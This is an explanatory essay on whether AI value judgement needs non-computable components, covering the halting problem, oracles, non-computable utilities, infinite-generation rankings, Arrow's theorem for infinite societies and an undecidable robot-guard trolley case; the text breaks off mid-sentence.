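# Whether Reliable AI Value Judgement Requires Non-Computable Components

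## Computable and non-computable functions, and what the claim says

Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies which questions a fixed, step-by-step procedure can answer. It dates from the 1930s, and its most famous results show that no procedure can correctly answer every case of certain precisely defined questions. Some writers apply these results to ethics and artificial intelligence. They argue that an AI system made only of computation can never be guaranteed to make sound value judgements, so a reliable system needs something more, perhaps a machine more powerful than any ordinary computer or a human who supplies the judgement. A value judgement here is a verdict on whether an action or outcome is good, right or better than another.

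Whether the argument works depends a good deal on what the mathematics proves, which is often less than it seems to prove. "Non-computable" has an exact meaning, which is not the same as very hard, mysterious, or beyond present-day AI.

### Turing machines

Before electronic machines, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, simplified that person's work into the operations of an imaginary machine. The machine has a paper tape divided into squares, each either blank or containing one symbol from a finite set. It scans one square at a time and is always in one of finitely many internal states. Its program is a fixed table that lists what happens for each combination of state and scanned symbol: the machine writes or erases a symbol, or moves one square left or right, and then enters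 its next state.

Suppose a Turing machine must decide whether the number of strokes in a row on its tape is even. Two working states are enough, "even so far" and "odd so far". The machine starts in "even so far", moves along the row, and switches states at every stroke. At the first blank square, it prints 1 or 0 depending on its state. Ord uses the same task as his first illustration in *Hypercomputation*, a 2002 survey of hypothetical machines that could compute more than Turing machines can.

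Turing also showed how to build a universal machine, which reads another machine's table from its own tape and then does what that machine would do. General-purpose computers work on this principle. Given enough memory, every known digital computer is equivalent to a Turing machine in what it can compute, and so are networks of computers and standard quantum computers (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler 2014, *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*). A language model running on digital chips is also a program in this sense, even though its numerical weights were set by training rather than written by a programmer.

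A function is computable if some fixed program returns its value for every input after finitely many steps. The inputs may be numbers, texts or descriptions of situations, since people can encode all of these as strings of symbols. A yes-or-no question about infinitely many cases is a function that returns 1 for yes and 0 for no. The question is undecidable if no program answers it correctly for every case.

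Most yes-or-no questions about the whole numbers are undecidable. Programs are finite texts, so one could in principle put them all in a numbered list, and Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets implies that no such list can cover every one of these questions. This argument gives no specific example of an undecidable question, however, and nearly all the questions it covers are patternless sequences of yeses and noes that nobody could state.

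### The Church–Turing thesis, and a different thesis about physics

A Turing machine is an exact mathematical object. "Following a procedure" is an everyday notion. The Church–Turing thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church reached independently, connects the two: whatever a person can work out by an effective method, a Turing machine can compute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for a method to count as effective:

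1. It consists of finitely many exact instructions.
2. Carried out without error, it produces the result in finitely many steps.
3. A human being could carry it out, at least in principle, with only paper and pencil.
4. It demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that person.

Turing thought that every argument for the Church-Turing thesis was fundamentally an appeal to intuition. Later logicians have offered proofs, but none has settled the matter. The evidence for the thesis is still strong, because Church, Turing and others started from quite different definitions of a calculable function and all arrived at the same class of functions.

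For ethics, the most important condition in the Church–Turing thesis is that the work it covers must need no insight. Someone who holds that moral judgement takes insight can therefore accept the thesis. But the thesis does not support the idea that insight can reach answers that rote work cannot.

A much stronger thesis often goes by the same name. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy. Researchers sometimes adopt this claim about nature as a working assumption. Wolpert (2024) does so in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* to ask whether a computer could be simulating the universe. But the arguments for the original thesis do not support this one. The agreement among many definitions of calculation by a human clerk is evidence only about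 what clerks can calculate and leaves open what a physical device might do. For this reason, Piccinini (2011) separates a mathematical thesis from a physical one in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the truth of the physical thesis an open question. Turing's student Robin Gandy gave the best-known argument for it. He took as axioms that a machine's parts have a minimum size and that no signal travels faster than light, and proved that any device satisfying the axioms computes only what a Turing machine can compute. The proof does not cover machines with continuously varying quantities, and critics have described other devices that do not satisfy the axioms. Failure to simulate a physical process is weak evidence against the thesis, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in the blog post *Does fermion doubling make the universe not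 a computer?* He distinguishes what current methods can simulate from what any Turing machine could, and warns against calling a piece of physics non-computable because the first method someone tried did not work.

If the physical thesis is true, it applies to brains, so a Turing machine could in principle reproduce a wise person's verdicts, including those reached by insight. If it is false, some physical system does something that no program can imitate, but that system need not be a brain, and its behaviour may have nothing to do with values.

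### The halting problem

The standard example of an undecidable question is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. People usually credit the problem to Turing, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to the logician Martin Davis in the early 1950s. Turing's 1936 theorem concerned the closely related question of whether a machine keeps printing digits forever.

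To prove this, suppose there were a program H that took the text of any program and any input, and always correctly determined whether the program stops on that input. Then H could be used to write another program, D. Given the text of a program P, D runs H to check whether P stops when given its own text as input. If H outputs yes, D loops forever; if H outputs no, D stops. Suppose D is given its own text. If D stops, then H must have output yes, so D loops. If D loops, then H must have output no, so D stops. Both cases are contradictory, and the only assumption we made was that H exists, so H cannot exist.

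The theorem rules out a single program that handles every case, but not programs that handle a great many. It also does not apply to other kinds of machine, if any exist.

Running a program for long enough will show that it stops, if it ever does, but waiting alone can never show that it will run forever. The halting problem is therefore semi-decidable, which means that some program can confirm every yes answer but may run forever when the answer is no.

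### Oracles, and answers that are never final

In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing supposed "a kind of oracle" that solves problems of a certain class, and said nothing about its nature except that "it cannot be a machine". His oracle machines follow an ordinary table of instructions, except that the table has no entry for one special state. When the machine enters that state, the oracle answers the yes-or-no question written on a marked part of the tape, and the answer determines which of two states the machine enters next. An oracle is therefore a source outside a program that answers the program's queries, with no account of how it finds the answers.

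Turing had in mind questions about whether a function of a certain simple, computable kind equals zero for infinitely many inputs. Fermat's last theorem can take this form, and Andrew Wiles proved it in 1994, so a question can belong to an undecidable class and still be answered.

Turing then applied his earlier argument to oracle machines. He showed that no oracle machine can always determine whether an arbitrary machine with the same oracle will go on printing digits forever. Adding an oracle to an AI system to remove its blind spots would therefore probably leave the enlarged system with blind spots about different questions.

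A less exotic way past the boundary is to let a procedure revise its answer. In *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, Putnam (1965) considered procedures that may do this any finite number of times. The last answer is always correct, but nothing indicates that it is the last. Functions that a program can work out in this way are called limit-computable. The halting problem is an example. A procedure can print "no", run the program being tested, and change the output to "yes" if the program stops. This takes at most one revision, but an observer who still sees "no" after a million years cannot tell whether the answer will change.

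It follows from Putnam's theorem that the yes-or-no questions such procedures eventually get right are exactly those that an ordinary program could answer with an oracle for the halting problem. With the oracle, one can also tell when an answer is final. This matters for moral judgement because a judge who will eventually be right, but cannot say when, is of little use to someone who has to act by a deadline.

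### The lookup table

Any function with finitely many possible inputs is computable, because a program can store a table listing the correct output for each input and look up the answer.

A moral case described in 1,000 bits takes up about 125 characters of plain text, or a sentence or two. There are 2^1000 such descriptions, or roughly 10^301. If each has a correct verdict, then a table with about 10^301 entries could list every verdict, and a program could look them up. The function from these cases to their verdicts is therefore computable, whatever the true theory of ethics is. The table itself is impossible to build, since the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Allowing longer descriptions, up to some fixed limit, makes the table longer, but the function is still computable. The same reasoning applies to an AI system with a fixed maximum input length, because it can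 receive only finitely many different inputs.

Nobody has to know how to fill in the table, because a function is computable if a correct program exists, even if nobody can identify it. For example, suppose the only question is whether it is ever permissible to kill one innocent person to save five. One program prints "yes" and another prints "no", so if the question has an answer, one of them is correct. No single dilemma can therefore be non-computable, however deep it is or however long philosophers disagree about it.

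A problem can be non-computable only if it covers an unbounded class of cases, because some program can give the right answers for any finite set of them. Turing defined a sequence of digits that no single program can compute in full. He wrote that, as far as anyone knew, it was possible to calculate any given number of its digits, but not by one uniform process, and that beyond a certain point each further stretch would need an essentially new method.

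Englert and colleagues mention a stronger fact about the halting problem, which is that any program written to solve it must fail on infinitely many inputs. If a program failed on only finitely many, a programmer could use the same trick and add a table of corrections to get a perfect solution, which the theorem rules out.

A defender of the claim may object that this is a technicality, since nobody will ever have a table with 10^301 entries and what matters is whether a program of manageable size exists. The objection has some force, because an unbounded idealisation can be informative about bounded systems. Every real computer has finite memory, so its halting problem is technically decidable by running the machine until it either stops or returns to an earlier state. But no one can wait that long, and programmers rightly take the halting theorem as a warning that they will not find a neat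 general method.

But the objection also raises problems other than computability. A table that is too big is a problem of computing resources. Testing logical formulas by truth tables, one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, is an effective method that becomes unworkable once a formula has more than a few variables, and people respond with shortcuts and faster machines. Not knowing which verdicts to enter in the table is a problem of moral knowledge, which more powerful hardware would not obviously solve. Showing that computation itself falls short requires a proof about an unbounded class of cases.

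### What a "non-computable component" might be

Proposals to add something beyond computation differ a great deal in what they would add.

A hypercomputer is a hypothetical machine that would compute a function no Turing machine computes, so it is the one component that is non-computable by definition. Nayebi (2012), in *Practical Intractability*, quotes the philosopher Jack Copeland's broader definition of it as any information-processing machine that achieves more than a human clerk working by rote. Ord's survey covers ten models of hypercomputation. Nayebi complains that the models depend on either a completed infinity or an unexplained black box.

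A human being is a different but familiar kind of addition to an AI system. Turing's 1936 paper already mentions "choice machines", which halt at certain points until an outside operator makes a choice. The biographical entry *Alan Turing* describes his 1939 oracle as a mathematical tool, but also relates it to the intuition with which people see the truth of certain unprovable statements. Whether human judgement exceeds computation is disputed. Even if it does not, a person can be an excellent addition to an AI system because they have better moral knowledge or the standing to decide.

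An endless series of fair coin tosses will almost certainly be a sequence that no program generates, so in one sense a coin is a non-computable component. But it does not help with the halting problem, because the tosses carry no information about which answer is correct. Suppose a program with a fair coin could answer some question, giving the right answer in each case with a probability above one half. Then an ordinary program could answer the question too, by running the first program on all possible sequences of tosses, of increasing length, until one answer had more than half of the total probability.

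Outside information, such as a sensor reading or a patient's stated wishes, can make the difference between a good decision and a terrible one, and no amount of calculation can replace it. But any finite body of information would fit into a table, so a system without it lacks data rather than a non-computable component. Outside information would take a system past Turing's limit only if it were endless, non-computable and known to be accurate. Ord's models include machines with such sources.

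Finally, people sometimes call a component non-computable when they mean that they cannot inspect how it works. This confusion is understandable, since an oracle by definition gives answers without explaining how it reached them. But a component can be opaque and still be computable. A large neural network, for example, is opaque to its makers even though every step it performs is computation.

### "Usually judges well" and "is guaranteed to"

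People call a doctor reliable if her judgement is usually good, and the evidence for that is her record. "Reliable" can also mean guaranteed, which requires a proof that a system's judgements meet a stated standard in every case of a stated class. Undecidability is directly relevant only to this second meaning.

The halting problem is non-computable because no program can correctly answer, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. Englert and colleagues note, however, that simple criteria settle many cases. For example, a program in a language such as Pascal will halt if it has no loops, jumps or recursion. A checker that answers "yes" for these programs and "don't know" for the rest is never wrong, and it can be guaranteed to give a correct yes or no if the guarantee covers only programs of this form.

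A proof that sound value judgement is undecidable over some unbounded class would rule out only a guarantee covering the entire class. Guarantees over narrower classes could still be possible, and the proof would not show that the system errs often, or that it errs on any case that will ever come up. Nor would a computable standard of good judgement be enough to make a system reliable. Somebody would still have to state the standard exactly, find a program that meets it and prove that the program does. Rice's theorem limits that last step, because it rules out a general algorithm for deciding whether any given program meets such a standard.

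### The claim in three premises

With these distinctions in place, the argument that a reliable AI judge needs a non-computable component requires three premises:

1. Sound value judgement requires answers that no program can give.
2. Something other than a program can give those answers.
3. People can connect that source to an AI system and have good grounds to trust it.

An argument that establishes only the first premise gives no reason to add anything to a machine. If neither a program nor anything else can give the answers, then neither humans nor computers can judge soundly in every case. Englert and colleagues construct a situation in which no algorithm can always recognise the morally better of two choices, but they explicitly make no claim about whether a human could. Even if a suitable source of answers did exist, a system that could not work out those answers itself would still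 need a way to tell that source apart from a faulty or fraudulent one.

"Non-computable" must also have the same meaning in both premises, and an informal version of the argument is most likely to fail here. It may use a theorem about Turing machines to establish the first premise and then a person to satisfy the second, on the grounds that people are not programs. But the theorem, where it applies, requires a source that is right in every case of an unbounded class. To treat a person as such a source, one has to show that the person would correctly judge every case the program gets wrong, however long and complicated the cases became.

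## Whether values themselves could be non-computable

If the correct ranking of outcomes were a non-computable function, every program would rank some outcomes wrongly, and the first premise of the argument would be well supported. A quick counting argument gives no support for the ranking being non-computable, although it makes this look almost certain. Three results about particular standards of value give stronger support, and all three depend on infinity.

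### The counting argument

By Cantor's argument, most yes-or-no questions about the whole numbers are undecidable, and the same argument applies to outcomes. If we ask whether each outcome on an infinite list is good, nearly all the possible sets of answers are non-computable. If the true set were picked at random from all of them, it would therefore be non-computable with probability 1.

Computable functions are rare among all functions, but nobody has a reason to think that a standard of value is picked at random from them all. The function that identifies prime numbers belongs to the same set, and a short program computes it. Any standard that people can state in words is a finite text, so stateable standards are exactly as rare among all functions as computable ones. Some stateable standards are non-computable, as the halting problem is, so a standard of value could be too. To show that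 one is, someone has to produce a believable standard and prove that no program meets it. The standard must also cover infinitely many cases, since a lookup table could handle any finite number.

### The button

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, offers a simple candidate for a non-computable value. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), he imagines an agent that gains 10 units of utility if it ever presses a certain button, on any day it likes, and loses 10 if it never does. One can write the history of its world as an infinite sequence of digits, with a 1 for the day of the press and a 0 for every other day.

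Suppose a program could compute the utility of any such history to within one unit. Given the history of all zeros, it must print a number close to −10 and stop. By then it has read only finitely many days, say 5,000. Now take a history that starts with the same 5,000 zeros but has the press on day 5,001. The program reads the same digits and prints the same number, but the correct value is +10, so no such program can exist. More generally, a computable utility function must be continuous, which means that a difference between two histories changes the total by arbitrarily little if it comes late enough.

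The program fails because it lacks evidence, and the proof does not use the halting theorem. A machine with an oracle for the halting problem would fail on the same two histories, because it too must answer after reading finitely many days. The oracle would help only if the machine were given a program that generates the history, because whether the button ever gets pressed would then be a halting question.

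Demski expects some readers to ask what it could mean for a computable agent to have non-computable preferences. For example, a person could want a piece of software never to crash, even if their brain does nothing beyond computation. A Turing machine could then reproduce everything the person would ever say or do about the software, but whether the software ever crashes is a separate fact.

Such an agent can still act sensibly. Demski borrows from the Jeffrey–Bolker version of decision theory, in which an agent assigns values directly to events it can think about, such as "I press the button this week", without evaluating a complete history. Suppose the agent gives probability 1/2 to never pressing, 1/4 to pressing on day 1, 1/8 to day 2, and so on. Its expected utility starts at 0. After one day without a press, the probability that it will ever press falls to 1/3, and its expected utility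 falls to about −3.3. After two days the figures are 1/5 and −6, and after ten days they are 1/1025 and almost −10. These calculations need only simple arithmetic. Since pressing now is worth 10, the agent presses at once.

A review published beneath the essay points out that this works because the probabilities are convenient. If the agent instead believes that coin tosses picked a random program at the start of time, and that the press comes on day n if that program stops at step n, a program can still calculate the chance of a press on any given day. But the chance that a press ever comes is Chaitin's constant, a well-known non-computable number. A program can produce lower bounds that get closer and closer to it, but cannot calculate how close they are.

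Demski prefers logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims so that no simple betting strategy can exploit them without limit. He concedes that it does not guarantee correct beliefs about whether programs halt. If waiting had some benefit each day, an agent of this kind, like a person, could put off pressing the button forever while still believing that it would press it.

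The problem disappears if there is a deadline for the press or if the stakes shrink quickly enough over time. If the press must come within 10,000 days, a program can read all of them. If a press on day n is worth 10/2^n and no press is worth nothing, the first two weeks of history determine the utility to within a thousandth of a unit. Shrinking the stakes changes the original preference, though, because the agent now cares mostly about when the button is pressed rather than whether it is.

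### Fairness to endless generations

Economists face a problem similar to the button example when they compare policies whose effects never end. They describe each policy by an infinite stream of numbers, the welfare of generation 1, generation 2 and so on. A long utilitarian tradition holds that the date of a person's birth makes no moral difference, so if two generations swap their welfare levels, the new stream should be exactly as good as the old one (economists call this anonymity). If some generation gains and none loses, the new stream should be better (the Pareto condition). The ranking should also be transitive and complete, meaning that it compares every pair of streams. Adding up welfare does not produce such a ranking, because the sums are usually infinite.

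Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a ranking with all these properties exists. *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame 2007) sketches the proof. It starts with a partial ranking, in which one stream is better than another if, after some reshuffling of finitely many generations, it is at least as good for every generation and better for at least one. This partial ranking is fair and sensitive but leaves many pairs uncompared, such as (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …). A general lemma then guarantees that the ranking can be completed without contradiction. The lemma rests on the axiom of choice, according to which one can pick a member from each of infinitely many sets even where no rule determines which member to pick. The proof therefore doesn't show how the completed ranking would order any particular pair that the partial ranking left open.

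Zame showed that this does not depend on Svensson's method. In the simplest case, welfare can only be 0 or 1. Suppose two streams are produced by flipping a fair coin for each generation in each stream, and suppose the ranking is measurable, meaning that events like "the first stream is better" have a probability at all. Reshuffling finitely many generations never changes how the streams rank, and by the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law, a theorem of probability theory, events of this sort have probability 0 or 1. By symmetry, "the first is better" and "the second is better" are equally probable, and they cannot both be certain, so both have probability 0. Two random streams therefore almost surely tie, which implies that some fixed stream ties with almost all others. Reversing the welfare of generation 1 in every other stream makes each of them strictly better or strictly worse than it was, so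 those that tied with the fixed stream no longer do. But reversing one fair coin leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so almost all streams must still tie with the fixed stream. This contradiction shows that the ranking cannot be measurable.

Robert Solovay showed in 1970 that the usual axioms of set theory, with only a weak form of the axiom of choice, are compatible with there being no non-measurable sets. These axioms therefore cannot prove that a fair and sensitive complete ranking exists, although the weak form of choice is enough for nearly all of formal economics and classical analysis. Zame showed that even with the full axiom of choice, nobody can explicitly define a ranking and prove that it has the required properties.

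One of the preliminary theorems in Zame's *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* is false. The theorem was that any fair ranking must fail to separate almost all pairs, but in a correction to the paper, Greinecker and Nielsen construct a fair ranking that strictly separates almost all of them. They also show that the main theorems still hold, because their proofs use the faulty step only for measurable rankings, where it is valid.

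Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached much the same conclusion by a different method. He required sensitivity only when infinitely many generations gain. Any infinite list of dates defines two streams that switch between good and bad times at each date, with one stream good exactly when the other is bad. A fair and sensitive ranking must place one stream above the other or rank them equally. Lauwers showed that removing some dates from the list can always change whether the second stream ranks higher. A set of lists is called non-Ramsey if removing dates can always move a list into or out of the set in this way, and mathematicians cannot prove that such a set exists without a strong use of the axiom of choice. Dubey and Laguzzi (2020), in *Social welfare relations and irregular sets*, later proved that the rankings require strictly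 more of the axiom of choice than either non-measurable or non-Ramsey sets do.

These results are too strong to help a believer in non-computable values. The halting problem is non-computable, but anyone can say in a sentence what a correct answer to it is, which nobody can do for a fair ranking of endless streams. There are many ways to fill Svensson's gaps, and no description singles one out. Adding an oracle for some question about whole numbers would not help either. A machine that reads two streams and answers after finitely many steps produces a measurable ranking whatever such oracle it consults, so Zame's theorem excludes it along with ordinary programs. A wise person would be no better placed to supply the ranking, because no definition they gave could be shown to be right.

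*The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers, 2014) argues for giving up completeness. In Lauwers's view, questions about policy for the distant future are moral questions, and only criteria that people can actually write down belong in the debate. Such criteria can satisfy at most two of completeness, equal treatment and sensitivity. Svensson's partial ranking is explicit, and one can extend it somewhat, for example by preferring a stream if its running total eventually stays ahead. *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics* (Pivato and Fleurbaey, 2024) surveys such results, including "core" rankings with which every acceptable ranking must agree.

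Most economists give up treating generations equally and discount the future, multiplying each generation's welfare by a weight that shrinks at a constant rate. If welfare is bounded and given by computable numbers, a program can calculate the discounted total to any accuracy. The moral drawback is that people in the far future count for much less. At a discount rate of 1.4 per cent, a dollar spent today must bring people 200 years from now about 16 dollars to be worthwhile, and at 2.7 per cent about 206. In an example from Lauwers, the discounted total is higher for felling a forest to extinction than for using it at a level that would last forever.

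Weakening the sensitivity condition can also make an explicit ranking possible. Suppose a stream has to count as better only if no generation loses and all but finitely many gain. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, prove that an explicit, fair and complete ranking then exists as long as the possible welfare levels do not include a set that continues endlessly both upwards and downwards, as the positive and negative integers do. If they do include one, every fair and complete ranking that meets this condition is non-constructive. When the levels are 1, 2, 3 and so on, the stream with fewer generations at the lowest level comes higher in their ranking. If the numbers are equal, the next level decides, and so on. Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020), in *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto*,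 found that under a somewhat stronger sensitivity condition, an explicit ranking exists only if there are finitely many levels.

An explicit ranking can still be non-computable. Applying the 2026 ranking requires knowing how many generations will ever fall to the lowest level and, as in the button example, no finite stretch of history is enough to determine that.

The difficulty disappears when the number of generations is fixed and finite. Adding up their welfare is then fair, sensitive and complete, and it takes only simple arithmetic.

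### A voting rule for infinitely many people

The economist H. Reiju Mihara found a case that does depend on the halting problem. It concerns Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem, about rules that turn individual preferences into a social preference over three or more options. Arrow set three conditions for such a rule. If everyone prefers x to y, so does society (Unanimity). Society's preference between x and y depends only on how individuals compare those two (Independence). There is no one whose preferences society always follows (Nondictatorship). In a finite society, no rule that produces a complete and transitive ranking meets all three conditions.

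In an infinite society, some rules for combining individual preferences satisfy Unanimity and Independence without having a dictator, as Peter Fishburn showed in 1970. Mihara (1997), in *Arrow's Theorem and Turing computability*, asked whether a program could carry out such a rule. He numbered the individuals 0, 1, 2 and so on, and considered only cases where some program can determine which of two options each individual prefers. The preferences of an infinite society then have a finite description, and a rule is computable if, for each pair of options, a program can compute society's preference from that description. He proved that any computable rule satisfying Unanimity and Independence has a dictator.

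The proof depends on which coalitions are decisive, meaning that society adopts their preference whenever all their members agree. Under Unanimity and Independence, for any coalition, either it or the group of everyone outside it is decisive, but not both. If there is no dictator, no finite coalition is decisive, so every coalition that includes all but finitely many individuals must be. For any program P, we can form a coalition of every individual n for whom P stops within n steps. If P stops at step 700, the coalition contains everyone from number 700 onwards and is decisive, but if P never stops, the coalition is empty and is not decisive. A program that could work out society's preference could therefore solve the halting problem. This problem does not arise under a dictatorship, because the program only has to look up what one individual wants.

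An infinite electorate can represent a practical decision. In Mihara's example, an agency must set policy on a new medicine before anyone knows how it will turn out. The agency asks a few experts for their preferences under each of infinitely many possible circumstances, and treats each expert in each circumstance as a separate voter. A dictator in this setting is one expert's preferences under one circumstance.

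Unlike the fair ranking of generations, this is a standard that a non-computable component could help to meet. In *Arrow's Theorem, countably many agents, and more visible invisible dictators*, Mihara (1999) defines a non-dictatorial rule and shows that a program could apply it with an oracle that decides whether a given program stops on only finitely many inputs, which is a harder problem than the halting problem. The rule goes through a list of all coalitions that a program can recognise, and counts each as a "majority" if infinitely many of its members belong to all the majorities so far.

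It is not clear that anyone should want this rule. If the coalition of even-numbered individuals comes first on the list, it beats the odd-numbered ones in every dispute. Arbitrarily thin coalitions can be decisive, as long as they are infinite, and economists speak of an "invisible dictator". Mihara (1997) also proved, in *Anonymity and Neutrality in Arrow's Theorem with Restricted Coalition Algebras*, that no rule for an infinite society can combine Unanimity and Independence with equal treatment of all individuals, unless the range of cases is rather limited. He also sees no strong case for supposing that a person could always answer the questions put to the oracle.

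With finitely many voters and options, every rule is computable because a table can store it, but Arrow's theorem then applies, so no rule meets all its conditions. Allowing gaps in society's ranking works better. For example, society could prefer x to y only when both members of a two-person council do, and otherwise express no preference. A program can easily check this, and neither member can dictate, though everyone outside the council might still object.

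### Requirements that nothing can meet

Arrow's theorem for finite societies shows that a standard can be unattainable for reasons unrelated to computation. Population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, has many such cases. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* describes several theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, one of which goes roughly as follows.

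If everyone in a population has a superb life, at welfare level 100, say, then raising them all to 101 and adding many people at level 1, whose lives are just worth living, does not make things worse. If enough people are added, putting everybody at level 2 instead is at least as good, because it removes the inequality. Putting everybody at level 3 is better still. But lives at level 3 are barely worth living, and surely some population with superb lives is at least as good as any population of such lives, however large. If the first population is one that good, the last population is both better than the first and not better than it.

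Each step appeals to a principle that many people find compelling, but together the steps form a cycle. No complete ranking respects all of these principles, so no program, oracle or sage could produce one. Mihara's result is different because rules that satisfy his conditions exist but cannot be computed. An argument for non-computable components based on the paradoxes of population ethics would confuse inconsistency with non-computability.

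Eckersley concludes that AI systems that help decide what happens to people, for example in medicine or criminal justice, should not have a complete objective function. He argues that learning one from human feedback would not help, since the supervisors' choices would reflect the same conflicts. He suggests letting the system treat some pairs of outcomes as incomparable, or assign probabilities to the possible orderings. He also proves that making only one comparison in a cycle uncertain is never enough to remove the cycle, because transitivity would settle that comparison from the others. At least two must be uncertain. The system still has to act when it cannot rank the outcomes with certainty, and Eckersley admits that none of the options, such as asking a human or choosing at random, is ideal.

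The alternative is to drop a principle. A total utilitarian adds up welfare and accepts that a large enough population at level 3 is better than the superb one. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any such choice into machines while people disagree so much about it. That may be right, but the objection is about moral disagreement rather than computability, since adding up welfare levels is clearly computable.

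### Whether approximation is enough

A program that works from the history alone cannot even approximate the utility in the button example, though engineers rarely need more than an approximation. The two possible values are 20 units apart, and both remain possible until the button is pressed. The best such a program can do is report −10 and change this to +10 if the button is pressed. The utility is therefore limit-computable, with at most one revision.

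The prospects are worse for Mihara's voters. Under a non-dictatorial rule, no finite coalition can affect the outcome, so a poll of the first billion individuals gives no information about what society prefers. In the medical example, the agency could work through any finite number of scenarios without getting closer to a verdict. I think this is a reason to doubt the standard, because a rule whose outcome is unaffected by any finite collection of people or circumstances is hard to recognise as a fair way of taking them into account.

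The fair ranking of generations can be impossible to approximate with a computable rule. In Greinecker and Nielsen's example, the set of pairs in which the first stream is better is as far from measurable as a set can be. Therefore, if the set of pairs on which a computable rule agrees with the ranking has a probability, that probability is zero, so no computable rule can be said to be usually right.

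Real choices are seldom like this. If two policies differ only in their effects on the next thousand generations, the decision-maker can compare them by adding up those effects, since everything afterwards is the same. If the effects may go on forever, the decision-maker has to rely on probabilities, as Demski's agent does. Those probabilities may be wrong, and under some beliefs a program cannot calculate them exactly. But human judges have not seen the whole future either, so sound judgement can hardly require it.

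## Moral cases that turn on undecidable questions

Even a very simple standard of value can lead to an undecidable question if the right choice depends on a fact that no program can always work out. "Release the innocent and hold the guilty" is a simple standard, but applying it requires knowing who is guilty. A few writers have used the halting problem to construct cases in which no program can always determine the morally decisive fact.

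### The engineer and the railway switch

Englert and colleagues were responding to proposals for autonomous weapons programmed to obey the laws of war. They develop their undecidable case through four versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about a runaway trolley and a railway switch.

In the first version, the trolley is heading for a group of children, and the only other track has workmen on it who would be severely injured. Neither choice is absolutely right. In the second, the switch already points to an empty track, but a notorious villain stands beside it, ready to divert the trolley towards the workers. A distant bystander can stop her only by shooting her. But she is changing her mind and would let the trolley pass, so shooting her would injure her needlessly. In the third version, she does pull the lever, but the switch has rusted and will not move. Shooting her is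 again the wrong choice, but the bystander cannot know this because he cannot see the rust. A human would do no better than a robot in any of these situations.

The fourth version has no hidden facts and no free decisions. The railway is replacing the rusted switch with an automatic one, and the engineer who wrote its software is the same villain, who seems to have repented. She gives a robot guard the complete source code, and the guard must decide whether to detain her. The software may be safe, or it may send a trolley onto a track where people are working, but only on a certain date or after a certain sequence of signals. The right choice is to eventually release her and let her install the software if it is safe on every input, and to keep her in custody if it is not. The code determines the answer, but Englert and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always find the right choice.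 They make no claim about how a human guard would do.

Hidden instructions of this kind do exist. The Michelangelo virus, for example, revealed itself only on a particular calendar date.

### Why fast software does not help

Suppose the engineer also promises that her software is fast, meaning that for some fixed number c, it finishes within c·n + c steps on every input of n binary digits. The guard's question is whether, given such a program and one marked instruction in it, any input makes the program reach that instruction. Proposition 10 of the paper shows that this question is still undecidable, even though the guard now knows that every run will halt, and roughly when.

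The proof turns every case of the halting problem into a case for the guard. Take any program B and any input y, and suppose we want to know whether B stops on y. We can write switch software, A, that works like this:

1. A contains the text of B and y as fixed data.
2. When A receives a string of signals, it counts them and ignores what they say. Call the number n.
3. A runs B on y for n steps and no further.
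4. If B has stopped by then, A jumps to the marked instruction, which sends the trolley towards the workers. Otherwise A leaves the switch alone and stops.

If B stops on y after 700 steps, any string of 700 or more signals makes A reach the marked instruction, so the software is malicious. If B never stops on y, no string makes A reach it, and the software is harmless. A guard that could always tell malicious from harmless software could therefore be used to decide whether B stops on y. No program can decide this for every B and y, so no program can be such a guard. A also satisfies the engineer's promise, because it simulates only n steps on an input of length n, and a cleverly designed counter keeps the extra work small.

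The promise that each run will be short does not help, because there are infinitely many possible inputs and the guard has to know about all of them. A robot that tries the inputs one after another will eventually expose any malicious program. But an innocent engineer will never go home, because the robot will go on testing a safe program forever.

An oracle for the halting problem would solve this case. The guard could write a program that tries every input in turn and stops at the first bad one, then use the oracle to check whether that program ever stops. No such oracle could supply the fair ranking of endless generations, so the engineer's switch supports the argument for non-computable components better than that ranking does.

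### What a guard can do about it

The proof requires inputs of unlimited length, but a real switch will receive only a limited number of signals in its lifetime, so the guard can settle the matter by testing every possible input. If the software reads 40 binary digits, there are about 1.1 trillion inputs, and a computer that tests a million per second will finish in 13 days. With 100 digits, it would need about 40 quadrillion years. A real guard's problem is therefore a shortage of computing time.

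Englert and colleagues concede that their result concerns the worst case, and that the programs that defeat a given guard may be rare and artificial. They add that their rarity is hard to measure. There are infinitely many programs, so "most programs" has no meaning until someone chooses how to count them, and the proportions depend heavily on how one encodes programs as strings of digits.

Rarity would not help much if an opponent can choose the program. An engineer who knows how the robot guard works can write software that the guard will misjudge. On an input of length n, the software simulates the first n steps of the guard's examination of that same software, and it diverts the trolley only if the guard has decided to release her by then. If the guard ever releases her, the software is malicious and the release was a mistake. If it never does, the software is harmless and the guard has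 locked her up without cause.

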